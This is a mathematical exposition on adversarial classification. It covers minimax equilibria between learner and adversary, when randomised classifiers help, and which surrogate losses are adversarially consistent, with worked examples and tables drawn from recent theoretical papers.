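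Suppose instead that both players can use mixed strategies. If the learner uses the left classifier with probability $q$, the adversary attacks whichever classifier the learner is more likely to use, and the expected error is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(q,1-q)$. This is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac34$. If the adversary goes first, it should send half of the inputs at 0 to each side. Each classifier is then wrong about every input labelled $+1$ and half of those labelled $-1$, so the error is again $\tfrac34$.

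The figure of $\tfrac12$ applies only to an adversary that has to keep the inputs at 0 together. In the game with $W_\infty$ balls, the adversary is allowed to split them and can guarantee $\tfrac34$, even if the learner responds with a single classifier.

| Who commits first | Adversary must keep the inputs at 0 together | Adversary may split them |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, to one classifier | 1 | 1 |
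| Learner, to probabilities | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Adversary | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last row is the same whether or not the learner may mix classifiers when it moves second. Once the data are fixed, a mixture's error is the average of its classifiers' errors, so at least one of them does no worse than the mixture. Mixing can therefore help the learner only if it chooses first.

### If the learner may use any classifier

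If the learner is not restricted to two classifiers, it can predict $-1$ everywhere, which is wrong on exactly half of the inputs whatever the adversary does. The adversary can move every input to 0, where the two labels are equally common, so every classifier is wrong half the time. The error is therefore $\tfrac12$ whichever player chooses first, and neither player has to randomize. The gap came from the restricted set of classifiers, and adding just the constant classifier removes it.

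We can see directly why mixing is useless under the zero-one loss when every classifier is available. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that the learner's random classifier predicts $+1$ at $\mathbf{x}$, and let $f_t$ be the fixed classifier that predicts $+1$ exactly where $p>t$. An adversary that attacks the random classifier moves an input labelled $-1$ to where $p$ is largest, or nearly so, and an input labelled $+1$ to where $p$ is smallest. The same moves work against every $f_t$ at once, because the regions where $p>t$ are nested. It follows that

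$$\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}\big(1-p(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\big)\,d\mathbb{P}_1+\int\sup_{\|\mathbf{h}\|\le\varepsilon}p(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h})\,d\mathbb{P}_0=\int_0^1R^\varepsilon(f_t)\,dt.$$

The left side is the adversarial classification risk of the random classifier, and the right side is the average risk of the fixed ones, so some fixed classifier does at least as well as the random one. In the three-point example, a fair coin toss between the two classifiers gives $p=\tfrac12$ on both flanks and $p=0$ in the middle. For $t<\tfrac12$, $f_t$ predicts $+1$ on both flanks and has an error of 1. For $t\ge\tfrac12$, it predicts $-1$ everywhere and has an error of $\tfrac12$. The average is $\tfrac34$, as before.

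The threshold $t=\tfrac12$ amounts to a majority vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses such a vote to derandomise classifiers that add random noise to each input. The method draws several noise samples in advance, runs the classifier once with each, and returns the most common answer. One motive is that in critical decisions the same input should always receive the same label. An exact majority vote at most doubles the adversarial error, since it is wrong only where the adversary can make the random classifier err with probability at least one half. A vote over a few fixed samples only approximates the exact vote, because the adversary can look for inputs on which those samples do badly.

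### Mixing with a restricted set of classifiers

If the set of classifiers is restricted, the learner may need to mix. Meunier and colleagues prove that mixing always closes the gap. Let $\theta$ stand for a classifier from the permitted set, $\ell$ for its loss, $\mu$ for a probability distribution over the set, and $\mathbb{Q}$ for a distribution of labelled inputs that the adversary can produce within its budget. Then

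$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{\mathbb{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(\mathbf{x},y)\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(\theta,(\mathbf{x},y))\big]=\max_{\mathbb{Q}}\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(\mathbf{x},y)\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(\theta,(\mathbf{x},y))\big].$$

The loss must be measurable, non-negative and bounded, and for each classifier it must be upper semi-continuous in the input. The set of classifiers can be almost anything, from two functions to all networks with a given architecture, and there may be more than two labels. In these respects the theorem is more general than Frank and Niles-Weed's, but it requires the learner to randomise.

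The zero-one loss meets the conditions if the scores are continuous and a score of zero counts as an error for both labels, which is the convention Meunier and colleagues use. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are unbounded, so they meet the conditions only if the scores are bounded, for example because the inputs and weights are bounded.

Randomisation removes the obstacle that ruled out Sion's theorem for surrogate losses. The expected loss is linear in both $\mu$ and $\mathbb{Q}$, however irregular $\ell$ is. The set of permitted attacks is convex and compact, so Ky Fan's minimax theorem applies.

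By the same theorem, the duality gap for a learner that cannot mix equals the amount it would gain by mixing. If the adversary goes first, the value is the same whether or not the learner can mix. If the learner goes first, it can get arbitrarily close to that value by mixing, but it may incur a higher loss if it must commit to a single classifier. In the three-point example with a splitting adversary, the gap is $1-\tfrac34=\tfrac14$.

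Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, find a similar pattern in a related problem, where the people being classified alter their own features in response to the classifier. The best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, since a deterministic classifier is a special case of a randomised one, and under certain conditions it is more accurate. They also show that, as the sample grows, the risk of the learned classifier approaches the optimum at the same rate with or without randomisation.

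#### Approximate and exact equilibria

The gap can be zero even when there is no saddle point. In the theorem of Meunier and colleagues, an optimal attack always exists, but the learner may have no optimal mixture. For any $\delta>0$, the learner still has a mixture whose adversarial risk is within $\delta$ of the game's value. This mixture and the optimal attack form a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium.

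The exponential loss was an earlier example of this. If every label is $+1$ and the scores must be non-negative and finite, the loss can approach zero but never reach it. Mixing several scores can't bring it to zero either, because an average of positive losses is positive.

An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or if it is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in the classifier, meaning that the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the weights vary. Continuous surrogate losses are lower semi-continuous when the scores depend continuously on the weights. The zero-one loss generally is not, because it counts a zero score as an error and so takes the higher value at its jumps. The theorem therefore guarantees only approximate equilibria under the zero-one loss for networks with continuously adjustable weights. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies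 in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm whose continuous-time limit converges to a mixed equilibrium.

### An adversary that pays for its moves

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove that their version of the game has no pure equilibrium. This looks like a contradiction of Pydi and Jog, who prove that a pure equilibrium exists for the zero-one loss on $\mathbb{R}^d$. But the payoffs are different. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the adversary wants to maximise

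$$\text{error}-\lambda\,\Omega(\text{attack}),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

where $\Omega$ is either the fraction of inputs that it moves or the average distance that it moves them. The penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection. Pydi and Jog describe this adversary as having a penalty in place of the limit $\varepsilon$ on each move. In fact the formula in Pinot and colleagues keeps the limit and adds the penalty to it.

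The adversary of Pinot and colleagues also cannot split mass, and their learner must use the sign of a continuous function. But they acknowledge that a pure equilibrium can exist without the penalty, so the penalty is the difference that matters here. In their example, the adversary shifts two bell curves towards each other while the learner keeps its boundary in the middle, which is the saddle point we found in the bell-curve game. They call it trivial because the adversary moves inputs even when the learner already gets them wrong or when the move cannot cause an error. They write that such an adversary, attacking an autonomous car, would have to be able to modify every image the camera might receive.

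Adding the penalty to the bell-curve game with $\varepsilon=0.5$ reduces the adversary's payoff by $\lambda$ for each unit of mass it moves. If the learner predicts $+1$ when $x>0$, the adversary moves only the inputs that it can push across the boundary. It moves inputs labelled $+1$ between 0 and 0.5 to the left of zero, and inputs labelled $-1$ between $-0.5$ and 0 to the right. The error is 0.309, as it was under the full shift. (The numbers in this example are original calculations.)

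But the learner now has a much better reply. The inputs remaining just to the right of zero all have the label $-1$, and those just to the left all have the label $+1$. By reversing its predictions within 0.5 of zero, the learner can cut its error to 0.067, lower than its error of 0.159 on clean data. The full shift prevents this improvement by also moving the $+1$ inputs that start between 0.5 and 1. These moves cause no errors against the original classifier, but they replace the $+1$ inputs that have left the strip next to the boundary.

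Pinot and colleagues show that something similar happens with every classifier, so no pair of pure choices is stable. They also show that in the penalised game a mixture of two classifiers beats any single one. Take a classifier $h_1$, and let $h_2$ be the learner's best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$. When the penalty is on the mass moved, the learner uses $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and $h_2$ the rest of the time. The adversary gains $1-\alpha$ from a move that fools only $h_2$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so it has no reason to make that move. A move that fools only $h_1$ is still worth making, but it succeeds only with probability $\alpha$.

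For the bell curves with $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.85$, the adversary's best payoff falls from 0.279 against $h_1$ to 0.242 against the mixture. The improvement in this example is always less than $\lambda/4$, so it goes to zero as the penalty does.

More generally, suppose we add the penalty on moved mass to the game of Pydi and Jog, which has value $V$ without it. The penalty can only reduce the adversary's payoff, so a learner that goes first can still keep that payoff to at most $V$. An adversary that goes first can use its old optimal attack, which incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda$, and so guarantees itself at least $V-\lambda$. The duality gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, so a small penalty can destroy the exact equilibrium but can't make the order of play matter much.

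The two values of a game can be equal even if one player has no optimal choice, so the missing equilibrium is not enough to support Pinot and colleagues' inference that an attack designed to work against every classifier is always strictly weaker than one designed for a particular classifier. Without the penalty, and with every classifier available, some deterministic classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error, and no mixture improves on it. This limits their other conclusions, that no deterministic classifier can be optimal against every attack and that adversarial training can therefore never give a perfect defence.

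### Averaging scores instead of drawing a classifier

If the loss $\phi$ is convex, the learner can average the scores of its classifiers instead of choosing one at random. Suppose that it draws $f$ from a convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members, and let $\bar f$ be the average of the functions in the mixture. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For every position $\mathbf{x}'$ and label $y$, then,

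$$\phi\big(y\bar f(\mathbf{x}')\big)\le\mathbb{E}_f\big[\phi\big(yf(\mathbf{x}')\big)\big].$$

This inequality remains true if we take the largest value of each side over all $\mathbf{x}'$ within $\varepsilon$ of an input $\mathbf{x}$, and then average over the data:

$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(\bar f)\le\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\Big[\sup_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_f\big[\phi\big(yf(\mathbf{x}')\big)\big]\Big].$$

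The right side is the adversarial surrogate risk of the mixture. The single function $\bar f$ is in the permitted set and does at least as well, so the learner doesn't need to mix. Meunier and colleagues derive the corresponding result directly from Fan's theorem, showing that the gap is zero for a deterministic learner when the loss and the set of classifiers are both convex.

In the three-point example, the scores $-x-\tfrac12$ and $x-\tfrac12$ average to $-\tfrac12$ everywhere, which is the constant classifier that closed the gap earlier. The table gives the learner's worst-case losses. The hinge figures were calculated for this comparison.

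| Learner commits to | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| The left or the right classifier | 1 | 2 |
| A fair coin toss between them | 3/4 | 1.25 |
| The average of their scores | 1/2 | 1 |

The lowest hinge loss that any function can achieve here is 1, because the adversary can force a loss of at least 1 by moving every input to 0. If the learner may use any weighted average of the two scores, the value of the hinge game is therefore 1 in either order, without any mixing.

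Jensen's inequality does not apply to the zero-one loss, which isn't convex. Averaging helps in this example, but it can also do harm. If two classifiers give scores of 1 and $-3$ to an input labelled $+1$, choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives the wrong label half the time, while averaging their scores gives $-1$, which is always wrong. Meunier and colleagues consider the convex case to be of limited use in classification because, according to earlier work they cite, no convex loss is a good substitute for the zero-one loss when there is an adversary (see the next section).

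### Why networks of a fixed size are different

The averaging argument also needs a convex set, and neural networks of a fixed size do not form one. For example, a network can take a single number $x$ as input and have one hidden layer of $n$ units, each computing $\max(wx+b,0)$ for some weights $w$ and $b$. Its output is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, so its graph consists of straight pieces with at most $n$ kinks. With $n=1$, one network can compute $\max(x,0)$ and another $\max(x-1,0)$. Their average has kinks at both 0 and 1, so no network with a single hidden unit can compute it.

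Averaging two networks' weights keeps the network size fixed, but it does not average their scores. Suppose two networks both compute $|x|$ as $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$, with the two hidden units in opposite order. The first has input weights $1$ and $-1$, and the second has $-1$ and $1$. The averages of these weights are both zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. The set of possible weights is convex, but the loss is not a convex function of the weights, so the theorem for deterministic learners does not apply here either.

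Placing two networks with $n$ hidden units each side by side and halving their output weights gives one network with $2n$ hidden units that computes exactly their average score. For a convex loss, one network with $kn$ hidden units can therefore do at least as well as any mixture of $k$ networks with $n$ units each. If a mixture beats a single network with $n$ units, the reason may be its extra parameters rather than its randomness. To separate these two explanations, an experiment should also test the average score of the same networks.

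The average may still be easy to attack if all the networks in it are weak. Pinot and colleagues review several earlier defences that combined classifiers, and report that attacks designed for those defences defeated all of them.

Drawing one network at random requires running only that network for each prediction, whereas the average requires running all $k$. But the guarantee for the random draw assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities and not which network was drawn. If the learner makes a fresh draw for every query, an attacker who can submit the same altered input repeatedly will eventually get the wrong label. Against the fair coin toss in the three-point example, an attacker who moves an input from 0 to 1 succeeds with probability $\tfrac12$ on the first attempt and $\tfrac78$ within three attempts.

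## Whether solving the surrogate game minimises errors

The surrogate game has a value for every loss that meets the conditions of the minimax theorem, but a learner who gets close to this value may still make many errors under attack. Training never reaches the optimum exactly. It produces a sequence of score functions whose adversarial surrogate risk $R^\varepsilon_\phi$ approaches the minimum. A loss is adversarially consistent if, for every such sequence and every pair of class distributions, the adversarial classification risk $R^\varepsilon$ also approaches its minimum. No convex loss is adversarially consistent, including the exponential, hinge and logistic losses, even though the game with any of these three has a saddle point.

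### Near-optimal scores that are always wrong

The three-point data from the previous section are enough to show the failure. Half the inputs are at 0 with label $-1$, a quarter are at $-1$ and a quarter at $1$ with label $+1$, and the budget is $\varepsilon=1$. Let the learner use any score function and the exponential loss. (The numbers for this example are original calculations.)

The adversary can guarantee a loss of at least $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)=1$ by moving every input to 0. A score of zero everywhere has a loss of exactly 1, so the value of the game is 1. This score predicts $-1$ everywhere, so its error is one half, the lowest possible.

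Now let the learner use the score $-1/n$ at 0 and $1/n$ everywhere else. The adversary can move an input labelled $+1$ to 0, and an input labelled $-1$ from 0 to, say, $0.5$. The loss is $e^{1/n}$ in both cases, so the adversarial surrogate risk is $e^{1/n}$, which tends to the game value of 1 as $n$ grows. But the adversary can cause an error on every input, so the adversarial classification risk is 1 for every $n$.

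| Learner's scores | Exponential loss | $\rho$-margin loss, $\rho=1$ | Adversarial classification risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $-0.1$ at 0, otherwise $0.1$ | 1.105 | 1 | 1 |
| $-0.01$ at 0, otherwise $0.01$ | 1.010 | 1 | 1 |
| $-1$ everywhere | 1.543 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores in the third row have a much lower exponential loss than a constant score of $-1$, but they lead to twice as many errors. They are correct on all the clean data, so a test without an attack would not reveal the problem. The $\rho$-margin loss gives a different ranking. Its game value is $\tfrac12$, and scores close to zero have a loss of 1 under the worst attack, so a learner approaching the optimum must stop using them.

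Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues gave the original counterexample in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022). Frank and Niles-Weed adapt it to two classes with the same uniform distribution over a ball, and an attack budget large enough to move any input to any other. No classifier can do better than guessing in that version, even on clean data. But solving the surrogate game can also fail to minimise errors when the classes do not overlap before the attack, as in the three-point data.

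### Which losses are adversarially consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

$$C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)<\phi(0).$$

They assume that the loss is continuous and meets the conditions of the minimax theorem. The left side of the condition is the smallest expected loss at a point where both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss of a zero score. The condition therefore means that at such a point a learner can get a lower expected loss by committing to a label than by giving a score of zero.

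A convex loss never satisfies it. By convexity, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is at least the value of $\phi$ at the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, so

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ge\phi(0)$$

for every score $\alpha$. A score of zero gives equality, and hence $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)=\phi(0)$.

| Loss | $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Adversarially consistent? |
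|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.5 | 0.731 | yes |
| $\rho$-margin | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

The sigmoid loss is non-convex but not adversarially consistent. Its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always add up to 1, so every score has the same expected loss when the two classes are equally likely. Shifting the curve to the right makes zero a bad score in that case, which makes the loss adversarially consistent. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues had conjectured that a class of such shifted losses would be adversarially consistent, and the criterion confirms it.

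The criterion differs only slightly from the one for ordinary classification. In the paper on surrogate risk bounds, Frank proves that a loss is consistent without an adversary exactly when $C^*_\phi(\eta)<\phi(0)$ for every $\eta$ other than $\tfrac12$. With an adversary, the inequality must also hold at $\tfrac12$. Without an adversary, a classifier can label tied points, where $\eta=\tfrac12$, in any pattern, because each label is wrong half the time. But when an adversary can move inputs between nearby points, mixing the labels of tied points can let it cause errors on both classes.

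### How the proof excludes scores near zero

As with the slackness conditions for an optimal pair, the gap between a score function's adversarial surrogate risk and the game value has two parts. The first is how much more surrogate risk the worst attack causes than the optimal attack. The second is how much the learner could still lower the risk by responding better to the optimal attack. Both parts must shrink to zero along a sequence of score functions whose adversarial surrogate risk approaches the game value.

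If $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)<\phi(0)$, there are positive numbers $c$ and $\delta$ such that, for every conditional probability, any score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss at least $\delta$ above the best possible. Since the second part of the gap shrinks to zero, the share of attacked data with scores in this band must shrink to zero too.

If the adversary can move an input labelled $+1$ to a point with a score of zero or less, the input's worst-case loss is at least $\phi(0)$. Because the first part of the gap is small, the optimal attack causes nearly this much loss on most such inputs, so it moves them to points with scores no higher than $c$. Few attacked inputs have scores between $-c$ and $c$, so most of these inputs score below $-c$ and are misclassified. The same reasoning applies to label $-1$.

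The optimal attack therefore causes nearly every error that any attack could cause. The learner's scores are close to a best response to the attacked data. Since the criterion also implies consistency without an adversary, these scores produce close to the fewest possible errors on that data. By the minimax theorem for the zero-one loss, the adversarial classification risk then approaches its minimum.

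The three-point example shows where this argument fails for the exponential loss. Against the scores of $-0.1$ and $0.1$, moving every input to 0 causes a loss of 1.005, and the worst attack causes 1.105. These losses converge as the scores approach zero, but the first attack still causes errors on half the inputs and the second on all of them. An input labelled $-1$ has almost the same loss at a score of $-0.01$ as at $0.01$, although only the score of $0.01$ is an error.

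### Data for which convex losses still work

A loss that fails the criterion is inconsistent for some data, but not necessarily for the data at hand. Whether it is inconsistent for those data can depend on how many different classifiers are optimal. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives the definition needed to make this dependence precise.

Describe a classifier by the region where it predicts $+1$, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be two adversarial Bayes classifiers. Frank calls them equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set $A$ with

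$$A_1\cap A_2\subseteq A\subseteq A_1\cup A_2$$

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. In other words, wherever the two disagree, the learner may choose the labels in any pattern without raising the risk. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

Frank gives an example of a harmless disagreement, in which inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. Inputs labelled $-1$ have density $\tfrac15$ between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, and inputs labelled $+1$ have density $\tfrac35$ on the rest of the interval. For a budget $\varepsilon$ from $\tfrac18$ to $\tfrac14$, predicting $+1$ everywhere is optimal, with a risk of 0.1. Changing the prediction to $-1$ on any part of the interval from $-\tfrac14+\varepsilon$ to $\tfrac14-\varepsilon$ leaves the risk the same, because the adversary cannot move any input labelled $+1$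 into that interval and can still move almost every input labelled $-1$ out of it.

The choice does affect clean data. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac18$, predicting $-1$ on the whole of that inner interval halves the ordinary error, from 0.10 to 0.05. (The paper puts the saving near $\tfrac15$, but this appears to be a slip, because all the inputs labelled $-1$ together have a mass of only $\tfrac1{10}$.)

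The usual notion of uniqueness is too weak here because it ignores differences between classifiers where there are no data. If the data have a density, changing a classifier at a single point does not affect its ordinary risk, but it can raise its adversarial risk because the adversary can move inputs from a whole neighbourhood to that point.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) considers losses that are consistent without an adversary but have $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12)=\phi(0)$, such as the exponential, hinge and logistic losses. Frank shows that if the data distribution has a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

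The classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, for some optimal attack, the set of attacked points where the two labels are equally common ($\eta^*=\tfrac12$) has probability zero. In that case, the learner's best scores are away from zero on almost all the attacked data, and a version of the earlier proof applies.

If the optimal classifier is not unique, Frank constructs a sequence of scores that minimises the surrogate risk but not the classification errors. The function $\hat\eta$ from the proof of the minimax theorem extends the conditional probability after the attack to every point. The regions where $\hat\eta>\tfrac12$ and where $\hat\eta\ge\tfrac12$ are the smallest and largest optimal classifiers, meaning that they let the adversary cause the fewest and the most errors on label $-1$. Without uniqueness, some region between them is not optimal. The learner can give tied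 points, where $\hat\eta=\tfrac12$, a score of $1/n$ inside that region and $-1/n$ outside it. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk approaches its optimum, but the scores always give the labels of the suboptimal region.

Half of the result holds even if the data have no density. If an attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss leaves ties with probability zero, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent for those data. The earlier example with inputs at $-2$, 0 and 2 meets this condition, since the even split gives $\eta^*=\tfrac13$ at both meeting points. Convex losses are therefore adversarially consistent for that data set, but not for the one in this section.

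### The bell curves below and above the threshold

Frank gives a procedure for finding the adversarial Bayes classifiers of one-dimensional data with a density. Every such classifier is equivalent to a union of intervals whose endpoints are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so one can differentiate the risk with respect to each endpoint and set the derivative to zero. If the learner predicts $-1$ to the left of an endpoint $a$ and $+1$ to the right, and the densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ are continuous, this gives $p_1(a+\varepsilon)=p_0(a-\varepsilon)$. A similar condition holds where the prediction switches from $+1$ to $-1$. One then compares the risks of the few classifiers whose endpoints all meet these conditions.

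For two bell curves with equal weights and variances, the only candidates are a threshold halfway between the means and the two constant classifiers. Only the threshold is optimal if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means. The constant classifiers become optimal once $\varepsilon$ reaches that value, but they are not equivalent, because most ways of mixing their predictions are worse than either.

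In the game with means at $-1$ and $1$, convex losses are therefore adversarially consistent for $\varepsilon<1$ and inconsistent for $\varepsilon\ge1$. Frank's example of a bad sequence for large budgets has a positive score at just one point. With more such points, the adversary can cause an error on every input. Let the score be $1/n$ at every integer and $-1/n$ elsewhere. Every input is within $0.5$ of an integer and can also be moved to a non-integer, so a budget of at least $0.5$ is enough. The exponential loss under the worst attack is again $e^{1/n}$.

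When $\varepsilon<1$, these scores do not approach the optimum, because the value of the game is below 1. But it may be only slightly below 1, as these original calculations show:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Game value, exponential loss | Excess loss of the integer scores as $n$ grows | Lowest possible adversarial classification risk | Attacked data with $\eta^*$ between 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
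| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.309 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.460 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |

At $\varepsilon=0.9$ the loss is adversarially consistent for these data, but a classifier whose adversarial surrogate risk is within 0.006 of the game value may still misclassify every input under attack. Consistency guarantees only that a sequence of classifiers whose risk approaches the game value will eventually contain no such classifiers.

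If the two bell curves instead have the same mean and different variances, Frank reports that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique for every budget, so convex losses are always consistent. For the densities $p_0(x)=\tfrac16(1+x)$ and $p_1(x)=\tfrac13(1-x)$ between $-1$ and $1$, Frank finds that uniqueness fails only at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{3/2}-1\approx0.22$.

The least favourable example has inputs spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, with a conditional probability of $\tfrac14$ up to zero and $\tfrac34$ beyond it. For budgets up to $\tfrac13$, every threshold between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same adversarial risk, $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\varepsilon$, so uniqueness fails however small the budget is. Other ways of labelling this strip have higher risks. Opening a gap of width $2\delta$ at zero, as in an earlier example, restores uniqueness for $\varepsilon\le\delta$.

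Frank calls the original counterexample "fairly atypical". The failure also occurs with the evenly spread data, which are much less artificial, so it does not require the attack to destroy all information about the label. In the one-dimensional examples with classes of different sizes, uniqueness tends to fail for only a few budgets. Frank leaves open why this happens and how to check uniqueness in higher dimensions, such as for images.

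### How much surrogate loss buys how much accuracy

A learner also needs to know how close it must get to the game value. The excess adversarial classification risk is $E = R^\varepsilon(f)-\inf R^\varepsilon$, and the excess adversarial surrogate risk is $S = R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)-\inf R_\phi^\varepsilon$. A surrogate risk bound limits $E$ in terms of $S$.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that $E\le S$ for the $\rho$-margin loss. This loss has the same minimal conditional risk as the zero-one loss, so by the minimax theorems the two games have the same value. The $\rho$-margin loss is also never smaller than the zero-one loss, so $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)$. Subtracting the common value from both sides gives $E\le S$.

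Frank extends linear bounds to other losses. Suppose that some optimal attack on the surrogate loss keeps the conditional probability at least $\alpha$ away from $\tfrac12$ for almost all the attacked data, and that $C^*_\phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\phi(0)$. Then

$$E\;\le\;\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\frac12-\alpha)}.$$

The requirement that $|\eta-\tfrac12|\ge\alpha$ is Massart's noise condition, which statisticians usually impose on clean data but which here must hold after the attack. In the evenly spread example above, the clean data satisfy it with $\alpha=\tfrac14$, but every optimal attack creates ties. Frank leaves open which conditions on the clean data ensure that the attacked data satisfy it. The condition is unnecessary for an adversarially consistent loss, because the bound then holds with $\alpha=0$ for all data.

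The constant $(3+\sqrt5)/2\approx2.618$ comes from balancing two cases in the proof. Consider an input that the optimal attack does not turn into an error, though some other permitted move could. Let $\Delta=\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)$. Frank picks a cutoff score $\beta$ with $\phi(\beta)=\phi(0)-t\Delta$ for some $t$ between 0 and 1.

If the score at the point where the optimal attack puts the input has absolute value at least $\beta$, the worst attack causes at least $t\Delta$ more loss than the optimal one, so the factor is $1/t$. If the absolute value is less than $\beta$, the learner's expected loss there is at least $(1-t)\Delta$ above the best possible. This excess must account for both the missed error and any wrong prediction on the attacked data, so the factor is $1+1/(1-t)$. The two factors are equal at $t=(3-\sqrt5)/2$, where both are about 2.618.

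The following table gives the upper limits on $E/S$ calculated from the formula. The data at $-2$, 0 and 2 have $\alpha=\tfrac16$, and the evenly spread data with a gap have $\alpha=\tfrac14$.

| Loss | Any data ($\alpha=0$) | $\alpha=\tfrac16$ | $\alpha=\tfrac14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | no bound | 45.8 | 19.5 |
| Hinge | no bound | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 11.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
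| $\rho$-margin | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In the formula for the shifted sigmoid, $\alpha$ is the margin, not the noise level. The direct proof for the $\rho$-margin loss gives a limit of 1 in every column, so the general constant is not the best possible for that loss.

A simpler bound holds if some classifier has zero adversarial risk, for example because the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. An adversarial error has a worst-case loss of at least $\phi(0)$, so $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)/\phi(0)$ for every score function. If the minimum classification risk is zero, the minimum surrogate risk is zero too, so $E\le S/\phi(0)$. Under the exponential loss, a learner with an adversarial surrogate risk of 0.05 then misclassifies at most 5% of inputs under attack. This may be the most relevant case for images, where the classes seem to be well separated. However, the bound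 uses the loss under the worst attack. The loss measured with a particular attack may be lower, so it does not provide the same guarantee.

The remaining case is a convex loss with a unique adversarial Bayes classifier but conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$. Frank bounds $E$ here using two functions. One comes from the theory of Bartlett and colleagues for ordinary classification,

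$$\Psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-C^*_\phi\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big),$$

which gives the bound $\Psi(E)\le S$ when there is no adversary. The other, $H(z)$, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above the share of attacked data with $|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\le z$. The adversarial bound shrinks to zero with $S$, and it does so more slowly if more of the attacked data are close to a tie.

The exponential loss has $\Psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so without an adversary the bound on $E$ is roughly $\sqrt{2S}$. With an adversary, for the bell curves with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound shrinks roughly like the fourth root of $S$, apart from a logarithmic factor. By our own calculation, it falls below 1 only when $S$ is less than about $2\times10^{-7}$. A difference in risk cannot exceed 1, so the theorem confirms consistency here but is of almost no use to a practitioner assessing a trained network.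 Frank notes that some of the constants are artefacts of the proof and that nobody knows how far the bounds can be improved.

A simpler repair may be to keep a convex loss and choose the threshold that separates the two labels, instead of fixing it at zero. Frank reports that Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in this setting. In the three-point example, raising the threshold to $1/n$ turns the always-wrong classifier into one that predicts $-1$ everywhere, which is optimal. To choose the threshold, the learner must compare the adversarial errors at different thresholds after training.

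The disadvantage of replacing the convex loss with the $\rho$-margin loss is that the $\rho$-margin loss is flat for every misclassified input, so gradient descent gets no direction from the inputs that need correcting. Surrogate losses were meant to avoid this difficulty. The consistency theorem assumes that the learner has found scores close to the optimum over all Borel functions, but does not show that training can find them.

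### Should the adversary maximise loss or errors?

Robey and colleagues (2023) argue that adversarial training should instead be a non-zero-sum game, in which the adversary tries to cause classification errors while the learner still minimises a surrogate loss. One of their findings, as summarised in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), is that an attack that maximises the cross-entropy loss may fail to produce a misclassified input even when one is within reach.

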